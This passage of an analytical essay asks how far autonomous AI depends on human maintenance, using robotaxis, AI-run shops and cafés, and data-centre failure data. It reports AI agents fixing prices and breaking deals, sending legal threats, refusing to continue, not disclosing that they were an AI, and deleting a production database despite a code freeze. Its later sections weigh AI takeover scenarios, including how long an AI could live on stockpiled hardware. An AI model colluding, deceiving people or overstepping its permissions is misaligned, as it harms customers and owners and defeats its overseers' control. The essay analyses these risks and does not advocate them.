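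The operators have the better evidence on ordinary driving. A remote agent who has at most a few minutes an hour for each car can't be steering it, and the crash figures, though limited, would be hard to explain if the software drove badly. But events in San Francisco showed that the service can fail within an hour when remote help falls behind, and operators can't show how much their cars depend on help in normal conditions while they keep the rate secret. Waymo can reasonably answer the charge of hidden labour by pointing to the detailed description of remote assistance it published in 2024, but it published the number of agents only after Markey's inquiry had begun.

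The remedies so far either reduce the need for help or increase the supply of it. Besides marking blackouts, Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, though its representative gave the city no numbers at a hearing in March 2026. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary, which limits demand before a queue builds up. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

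Regulators have split responsibility for judging whether a fleet can cope with a shared failure. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it protested against Waymo's expansion. The commission's staff replied that road safety is a matter for the state's motor vehicle department, but they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved the expansion in August. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wants operators' emergency-planning duties to grow with their fleets.

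Waymo's fleet had passed 4,000 cars by September, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) cites a report that the company aims to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of that size would need about 470 agents on duty at any time. If only the original 70 were on duty, each would cover 286 cars and could give each car an average of about 13 seconds of attention an hour.

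## AI agents left to run shops and long projects

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents ongoing tasks such as running a shop, first in simulation and later with real money and employees. A robotaxi usually finishes its trip within the hour and can often pull over and wait for help when it can't handle a situation. An agent running a shop can't pause that way, its work never finishes, and each order changes how much money is left for the next one.

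### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built one of the best-known simulations, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and paid a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A helper agent did the physical jobs, such as filling the machine, and another model wrote the suppliers' replies. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours of real time. It ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

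None of these tasks is hard, and one person with no preparation played for five hours and finished with $844, counting cash and unsold stock. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. But Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs, and in the worst one it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, Sonnet after 102 simulated days and Gemini 1.5 Pro after 35.

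Most of the failed runs began when the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. When the helper reported that the goods weren't there, the agent only had to check again in the afternoon, but several agents treated the order as lost or the business as finished. In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI, then refused every prompt to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent daily legal threats to a supplier who had already delivered, and cut the deadline from 30 days to one second.

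The original mistake would have cost a few hours. It became a lasting failure because the agents based later decisions on it.

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because they ran out of memory, though each could reread only the most recent part of its history. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory. Sonnet also wrote itself long daily notes that it never looked up again. Some agents recovered by themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it inferred from the date of an email that its goods had arrived, and it began selling again.

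Newer models do much better. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor benchmark runs for a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. TechFeed reports that by late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the table with an average of $11,182 over five runs, and each run took between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. An agent would struggle to reach that average if its runs collapsed as often as those of agents in 2025.

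Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, so Opus 5 earned about 18% of that. Andon Labs calculated that figure, however, rather than measuring it from a human player. Five runs are also too few to rule out rare collapses. An agent with a 20% chance of collapsing in each run has a 33% chance of getting through all five. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending businesses of different sizes, adds that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

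An agent may also earn a good balance through conduct its owner would forbid. In a version of the test where agents compete and can email each other, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A real business that fixed prices with its rivals could face prosecution.

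### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the experiment into an office. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop consisting of a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

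Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to bear the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but brought them back within days, so the correction had no lasting effect.

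On 31 March 2025, Claudius described discussing restocking with a person at Andon Labs who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after writing a note about an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended, so nobody could have predicted from the first three weeks of a run whether the fourth would be safe.

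Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff.

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes a much healthier business that rarely had a losing week and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models. Some of the most useful changes were simple, such as always letting Claudius see what it had paid for each item and requiring it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

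Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. This "CEO", Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius.

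People still delivered goods and filled shelves, and Claudius couldn't pay suppliers, so it had to consult a person before every purchase. Employees also caught the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and another employee objected. Neither employee who stepped in seems to have been assigned to supervise the shop, and both happened to be reading the messages.

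Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Futurism reports that the agent also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent that copes with honest customers can therefore fail quickly when people try to cheat it.

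### Andon Market, San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. The founders didn't expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026).

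According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Luna found painters and contractors on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and chose two shop workers, though it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. It then wrote a staff handbook and has since picked the stock, set the prices and drawn up the rota.

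The workers open the shop, fill the shelves and greet customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company's staff also settle personnel matters, such as what a worker earns when Luna cancels a shift.

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Luna consults "the Board" if a tool breaks, if it lacks a capability or if it is unsure about strategy. Robotaxis request help in a similar way, and the evidence has the same weakness in both cases. An agent won't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't noticed, so its own account of its independence can't show how often it makes such mistakes.

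Some of the mistakes were obvious to everyone in the shop. Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day and ordered far too many scented candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which retells a New York Times report. Scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to ask Luna for each price by phone.

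The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. If that figure means sales, it looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and one worker on an eight-hour shift at $22 an hour costs $176, which leaves $74 for goods and everything else. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders said this was unlikely, but that models might improve enough during the lease to make a profit.

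In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) argues that the shop's only clear purpose was marketing for Andon Labs. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and the shop was losing money fast.

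### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. The company's staff told Mona to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. According to the Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026), Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers.

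Mona handled the daily ordering badly. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

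Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, the limited amount of recent text that a model can read at once. She told reporters that Mona "completely forgets" placing an order once it drops out of that window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). If she is right, an ordinary stock database that the agent has to consult before it buys anything would fix the problem.

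Switching to a better model did not make the café profitable. By November it was running on a newer one from OpenAI, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Over the summer, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because pastries were going to waste. Waste fell, but so did sales, because people who came in for lunch found an almost empty display and left. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue.

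Business had been much better in the spring, when the café took more than $5,700 in its first three or four weeks, or more than $200 a day. With fewer than ten purchases, each customer would now have to spend more than $20 to match that. The decision about the pastries isn't the only possible cause of the fall, because some of the early customers may have been curious visitors who came only once.

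### Four ways to fail

These stories are funny, and it is tempting to file them all under incompetence. But an owner would fix them in different ways.

Some errors were factual. The simulated agents treated goods as delivered when they were still on their way, and Claudius gave out a payment account that didn't exist. Checking the inventory or the account settings would have revealed these mistakes, so they support premise 3, that noticing errors takes outside information. They give little support to premise 4, because a program could have supplied that information as easily as a person.

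Other failures came from the agents' tools and memory. Mona lost track of its orders, and Luna lost track of its own policy. In its worst run, o3-mini typed the names of its tools for about 1,300 messages without using them. Conventional software can fix much of this, as the better inventory system did for Claudius.

Errors of judgement are harder to fix because no sensor can detect that a manager is pursuing the wrong goal. Mona had information that pastries were going to waste, and its decision stopped the waste, but it did not weigh this against the loss of customers. Baristas could see people walking out, but somebody had to connect that to a decision made months earlier.

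The business itself may also have been a poor idea, since a shop that sells candles, board games and books about mushrooms and pays $7,500 a month in rent might lose money under any manager. Neither the shop nor the café was compared with a similar business run by a person, so their losses don't show how much worse the agents did than a person would have. A profit wouldn't have shown that Luna could run unattended either, because workers and founders would still have been correcting it.

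Each trial is a single case. Andon Labs runs and publicises the trials and supplied many of the figures, and it gains attention from a comic disaster as well as a success. Visiting journalists have confirmed some of the results, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often the company's staff intervened. A weekly count of interventions would be a better measure of unattended operation than the bank balance.

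### Projects with tests and an end

Agents have done better on some long programming projects. Under an engineer's supervision, coding agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to Rust. Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping its behavior the same. This can be an enormous job, but its other differences from shopkeeping matter more than its size.

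First, the agents had a test suite. The new version of a program should do what the old one did, so a test can compare the two and reveal a mistake within minutes. This gives the agent ground truth, which also makes programming suitable for training with automatic rewards.

A shop's feedback is slow and noisy by comparison. Suppose a café averages nine customers a day, who arrive independently, and a bad decision drives away a fifth of them. With the same error rates as in the monitoring example (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall), the manager needs about a month of sales from before the decision and another month from after it to notice the loss. Over that time, a change in the weather may also affect sales.

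Most steps in a port are also reversible. Programmers keep every earlier version of their files, so an agent can undo a bad change and try again, and users don't see the changes until somebody releases the new version. Mistakes in a shop are harder to undo, because Luna can't return a painted wall to its earlier state so easily and the 120 eggs will spoil.

A port also ends. Once the new program passes its tests, the agents can stop and a person can inspect the result before anyone relies on it. Mona's job is ongoing, so the café's owner has to judge Mona's work while the business is running, and an error can take months to cause harm.

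These conditions also make METR's tasks cleaner than most paid work, so a long time horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent can run a shop. Even under these conditions, a port can pass every test and still fail for a user who relies on something the tests don't cover.

Programming also becomes dangerous when the steps can't be undone. A code freeze didn't stop Replit's coding agent from deleting a production database in 2025, because the agent could still delete the data. If it had been working on a copy, the damage from the same command would have taken a few minutes to repair. Anthropic avoided a similar risk by giving Claudius no way to make payments.

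In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents also acted outside their authorised scope, and developers paused some of their work and added monitoring.

The table compares the agents that had a business to run:

| Task | Duration | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 2,000 messages | None, apart from automatic prompts to continue | $500 became $2,218 on average, but the worst run sold nothing |
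| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 | One simulated year | None | $500 became $11,182 on average |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Restocking, supplying goods, pointing out mistakes | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Restocking, approving purchases, stopping bad deals | Few weeks with a loss |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Lease, permits, personnel matters, all physical work | Still losing money in September |
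| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Making and serving coffee, objecting to odd orders, changing the model | No profit by November |

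## Power, hardware and repair

Mona and Luna could go on losing money for months because the computers that ran their models stayed on. People in power stations and data centres, the buildings that hold large numbers of computers, kept those computers running, and neither agent helped. An agent with better business sense would still have needed someone to replace a broken fan. Premise 2 covers this kind of wear as well as drift, and premise 4 covers the repairs.

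### From the next second to the next decade

| Time scale | What a data centre needs | What provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | Power that matches demand, and cooling | Mostly automatic controls, with operators on duty |
| Days to months | Replacement chips, memory, cables and disks, and fuel for generators | Technicians, suppliers and drivers |
| Years | New generations of chips, pumps, batteries and transformers | Factories in many countries |

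Power lines store almost no energy, so grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. AI training makes this harder because many chips can start or stop work together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, describes tens of thousands of chips doing this, which could change the site's power use by tens of megawatts in an instant. If a home uses 1 kilowatt on average, a 30-megawatt jump is like 30,000 homes switching on at once.

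Data centres have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 25,000 litres an hour, and someone has to deliver it before the tanks run dry. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reports that power problems remain the top cause of serious outages, and that operators find it harder to hire staff and are short of electrical skills.

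People cause some outages too. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that outages from human error happen most often because staff didn't follow established procedures. As with human reviewers, an owner has to subtract the failures staff cause from those they prevent.

### A failure every three hours

The best public figures on hardware failure come from training runs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. In 54 days, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours on average. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 220 to faulty GPUs and their memory.

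The individual GPUs were fairly reliable, with one interruption for about every 5.8 years of GPU running time (3.1 hours × 16,384 GPUs). But the GPUs worked in lockstep, so one failure could stop them all. If each GPU, with its share of the network and software, causes an interruption every $M$ hours on average, a job on $N$ GPUs is interrupted every $M/N$ hours on average.

Newer clusters show the same pattern. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The table assumes eight GPUs per server for this job. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller Korean cluster that trained a model in late 2025.

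| Cluster | GPUs | Average time between failures | Running time per GPU for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Korean cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 years |

The companies count failures differently, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. A job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate and every 50 minutes at the later job's rate. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. The network alone could cause more than half of those failures. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that the first failure would probably come within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

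Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly in the Llama 3 job only three times in 54 days. Automation handled the other interruptions. In a typical automated recovery, software identifies the faulty server, substitutes a spare, loads the last saved copy of the model and resumes training. The job was doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a large system can survive hundreds of failures with little human attention to the job itself. But the count of three doesn't include replacing parts. If each of the roughly 327 hardware-related interruptions had permanently disabled a different eight-GPU server, Meta would have lost 16% of its servers in under eight weeks. The real loss would have been smaller, because a restart fixes many faults and some servers fail repeatedly. Still, each time a program switches to a spare, there is one fewer spare until somebody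 repairs the broken machine.

Recovery also has to take much less time than the gap between failures. At 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job took Meta 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups so that the others could keep training while one group restarted. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

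### When restarting doesn't help

The Korean cluster had 63 servers, of which a training job needed 60. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a different server, the fourth would have stopped the job, after about 13 days on average.

Lablup, whose software ran the cluster, examined 12 cases in which the software automatically kept restarting a failed job. Training resumed in only four. Most of the others had software or network faults that persisted after each restart, and one job failed 30 times in a row. In another case, technicians had replaced broken hardware but nobody had renewed the licences for the GPUs, so the servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and the restarts failed for hours.

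People weren't always quicker. When they had to recover the job themselves, it could stay down for up to 53 hours if it failed at night or on a weekend. Although the cluster had staff, it was effectively unattended for some of that time.

Failures that produce no error message are the hardest to handle automatically. In Meta's later job, 37 of 678 interruptions came from bad numbers, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values of a model's two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

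ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system, checks for silent faults by monitoring the model's error for sudden jumps. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), it kept a job on 9,600 GPUs productive for 97% of a three-month run, but a silent fault had already begun to corrupt the training by the time the system detected it. Meta's engineers instead wrote a tool that runs exactly the same training on different servers and flags any server whose results differ. A program can make this comparison without a person, and it supplies information that a faulty server's own record lacks, as premise 3 requires.

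### Two years under the sea

In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube of 864 servers onto the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where nobody could touch them for two years. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* gives the number under water as 855, not 864, and reports that six of them failed, compared with eight of 135 on land.

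The one-eighth figure is uncertain because there were so few failures. ITPro's counts give a 95% confidence interval of about one-third to one twenty-fourth. Sealing the servers almost certainly helped, but the trial doesn't show precisely how much.

Microsoft suspected two main causes. The tube contained dry nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and nobody was inside to bump into things. If the second explanation is right, some repairs in an ordinary data centre fix damage done during other repairs.

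People still supported the trial from outside. They monitored the servers, and the local grid supplied the electricity. Marine specialists needed a barge, winches, robots and unusually calm seas to retrieve the tube. Microsoft's design for a data centre without staff included no repairs. Servers that failed early would stay switched off, and a crew would replace the whole set after about five years.

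Whether that plan works depends on the failure rate. AI hardware seems to fail much more often than Natick's servers did. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If failures continue at a constant rate and nobody repairs anything, this is what remains:

| Failure rate | Left after one year | Left after five years | Servers needed at the start to have 1,000 left after five years |
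|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, under water | 99.6% | 98% | 1,018 |
| Natick, on land | 97% | 86% | 1,165 |
| IBM, 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 3,360 |
| IBM, 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 21,700 |

The IBM rows are too pessimistic for servers that recover after a restart. All four rows are too optimistic in another way, because old equipment usually fails faster than new equipment, and one broken pump can overheat every server that depends on it. Spares and sealing could replace most technician visits for a planned interval of a year or two, but not indefinitely, because neither produces new parts.

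Microsoft has since ended the project, though Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centre operations, said it had worked. An engineer at another company told ITPro that underwater servers are hard to update or upgrade, which matters when each new generation of chips is much better than the last. An owner may therefore send people to a data centre to replace hardware long before it wears out.

### If an AI killed everyone

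AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers the most extreme takeover scenario, in which a powerful AI kills every human at once. It argues that, in something like today's world, the AI would probably doom itself because of this dependence. Power stations need staff and spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers learn much of the necessary skill from experience and from each other, and may never have written it down.

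AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could work out these skills for itself, but argues that it would have to practise before it could be confident. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and can't run a chip factory. If an AI killed everyone before practising, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

An AI could instead practise making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid before attacking. The objection is that people would notice this much more easily than they would discover that its goals differed from theirs. The AI might also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it could replace them. But those workers are spread across the world, so AI Impacts thinks getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than winning over one small group.

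An AI might also not care whether it survives. But an AI with long-term goals would usually need to survive to achieve them, and one without such goals would have less reason to seize power. This is only partly reassuring, because some humans kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do the same.

### Living on what people left behind

Critics of the argument reply that an AI wouldn't need to keep the whole economy going. It could stockpile parts and maintain one small site. A site with 1,000 eight-GPU servers could run on an ordinary solar farm, with batteries for the night. Each server uses about 10 kilowatts, and solar panels produce perhaps a fifth of their rated output on average, so the site would need about 50 megawatts of panels.

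A stockpile could last a long time too. Suppose an AI needs $K$ working servers, has $N$, and loses a share $f$ of those in use each month. If the unused servers deteriorate just as fast, the stock lasts

$$T_{\text{worn}} = \frac{\ln(N/K)}{-\ln(1-f)}$$

months. If the spares don't deteriorate at all until the AI switches them on, it lasts about

$$T_{\text{stored}} = \frac{N-K}{fK}.$$

If an AI has 100 servers for each one it needs, and the failure rate is IBM's higher figure of 5% a month, the first formula gives 7.5 years and the second gives 165. The real figure would be somewhere in between, depending on how well the spares were stored. So a GPU's lifetime of five to seven years is a weak reason to think that an AI would run out of GPUs within a decade.

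But the calculation assumes that something can fetch and fit spare parts, clean the panels and replace the batteries. An AI without capable robots would lose its servers one by one, even if it had plenty of usable parts. With such robots, it might have decades to learn how to make new chips. The AI Impacts argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that attacks before robots can do general repair work than for one that attacks afterwards.

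*Takeover Not Required* challenges the claim that people would notice an AI practising. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but it gives only its author's view. It argues that AI won't have to seize infrastructure because people will hand it over to make money. In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and nobody treated this as an attempted takeover. People would probably also see an AI that learned to run a chip factory as a successful product.

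According to the essay, people may also be unable to use the AI's dependence on them as leverage. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Technicians could in principle stop servicing a dangerous AI's hardware, but their employers might depend on that AI by then.

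These replies weaken AI Impacts' case about the future more than its case about the present. Nobody has shown that current AI and robots could keep even one data centre running for years without people, so an AI that killed everyone now would very probably fail soon afterwards. This dependence protects people only if the AI aims to survive and judges its abilities correctly, and even then the AI could take control and leave people alive to do the repairs.

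### Cotra, Lee and self-sufficient AI

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain their power supply and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. This is a higher standard than surviving on leftover parts. Meeting it depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. A model capable of running a power station wouldn't count if people still ran all the power stations and there were no robots to take over.

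In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation moderated by Clara Collier. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

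Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots, and she also thinks it was the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee thinks that the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier mentions that a robot hand might compensate by combining several kinds of sensor, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to compensate for not seeing as people do.

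Lee's second objection is repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot may wear out a motor in its elbow after a week. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier but still haven't. Cotra asks whether he would accept extrapolating the trend if factories were making good robots and doubling output every year. He replies that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but that it is hard to predict when robots will become reliable.

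If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made about 5 million after nine years and more than 100 million after fourteen. But the number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. Factories that make 5 million robots a year can keep 50 million working if each lasts ten years, but only about 96,000 if each lasts a week. Cotra's ten years are therefore plausible if a few million durable robots are enough, and very hard to defend if AI needs 100 million or if the robots keep breaking.

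### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI without those workers would have the same problem.

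Cotra answers that chip production is a bottleneck for AI companies, so they have a strong reason to automate the work and train AI on it while the workers are still there. Cotra adds that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would make the factories much faster. He expects they have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines when something goes wrong.

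Neither side has measured how much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Lee's thought experiment is also weaker than it seems, because even if rebuilding the industry would take decades, an AI with a good stockpile and capable robots might have that long. Losing the workers would be fatal only if the tacit knowledge were impossible to rediscover or the stockpile ran out first.

### How many people would still be needed

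Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. These people wouldn't need any expertise.

Lee thinks such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of many jobs and still need somebody for the rest. Those jobs are also in different places. If a chip needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and a worker who climbs telephone poles in Ohio can't fill that role.

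The number of people an AI depends on matters for takeover scenarios. An AI that depends on 10 million people needs something close to a functioning society, while one that depends on only a few hundred might manage with volunteers or people it could threaten. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people each step requires, and track how the total changes.

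She also allows for a route that avoids humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work on tiny machines that copy themselves and are perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop.

### What would change their minds

| What happens over the next few years | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot software stagnates | She would expect the robot route to take longer | He broadly agrees |
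| Cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread quickly, even with poor hands | Supports her forecast | He would conclude that he was probably wrong |
| Specialised robots spread but humanoid ones don't | Supports her forecast if they take over more of AI production | A sign that people will keep an essential role |

These earlier signs matter because the forecasts themselves will take a long time to test. Cotra put the probability of there being no self-sufficient AI in 2036 at just under 50%, and Lee put it at well over 90%. Its absence would therefore favour Lee's forecast by only about two to one, while its existence would be much stronger evidence against his forecast.

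Meta is testing robots in its data centres that swap network cables, restart servers and push loose parts back into place, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). They are mostly arms and wheeled machines. Techstrong IT reports that Meta found robots not yet suited to some harder jobs, such as the extensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. People still supervise the delicate work. One inspection robot's camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, according to tbreak.

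So far this looks like Lee's third row, with specialised machines doing part of the job and people doing the rest. Cotra could fairly answer that robots are taking over tasks in AI production, which is what she said to look for. The trials would support her more clearly if Meta needed fewer hours of human work per thousand servers, including time spent repairing the robots. Microsoft, which has built simple robots to maintain its data centre networks, says that a whole data centre that maintains itself is "many years away". Such a data centre would still need somebody to deliver replacement parts.

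## Whether the maintenance has to be done by people

Software can be maintained without anyone handling the hardware. One program can read another's logs, change its settings, rewrite its code or retrain it. Premise 4, that only people can supply the missing information and carry out the repairs, is therefore easier to challenge for software than for hardware.

The strongest objection is that upkeep is a task, and AI systems can learn tasks. Upkeep is fairly well suited to training because software can often check the results, as the Python interpreter did in *Absolute Zero*. A repaired service answers requests again, and a repaired program passes its tests. If agents learn upkeep the way they learned programming, premise 4 will stop being true. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure their progress.

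### Repairing a live service

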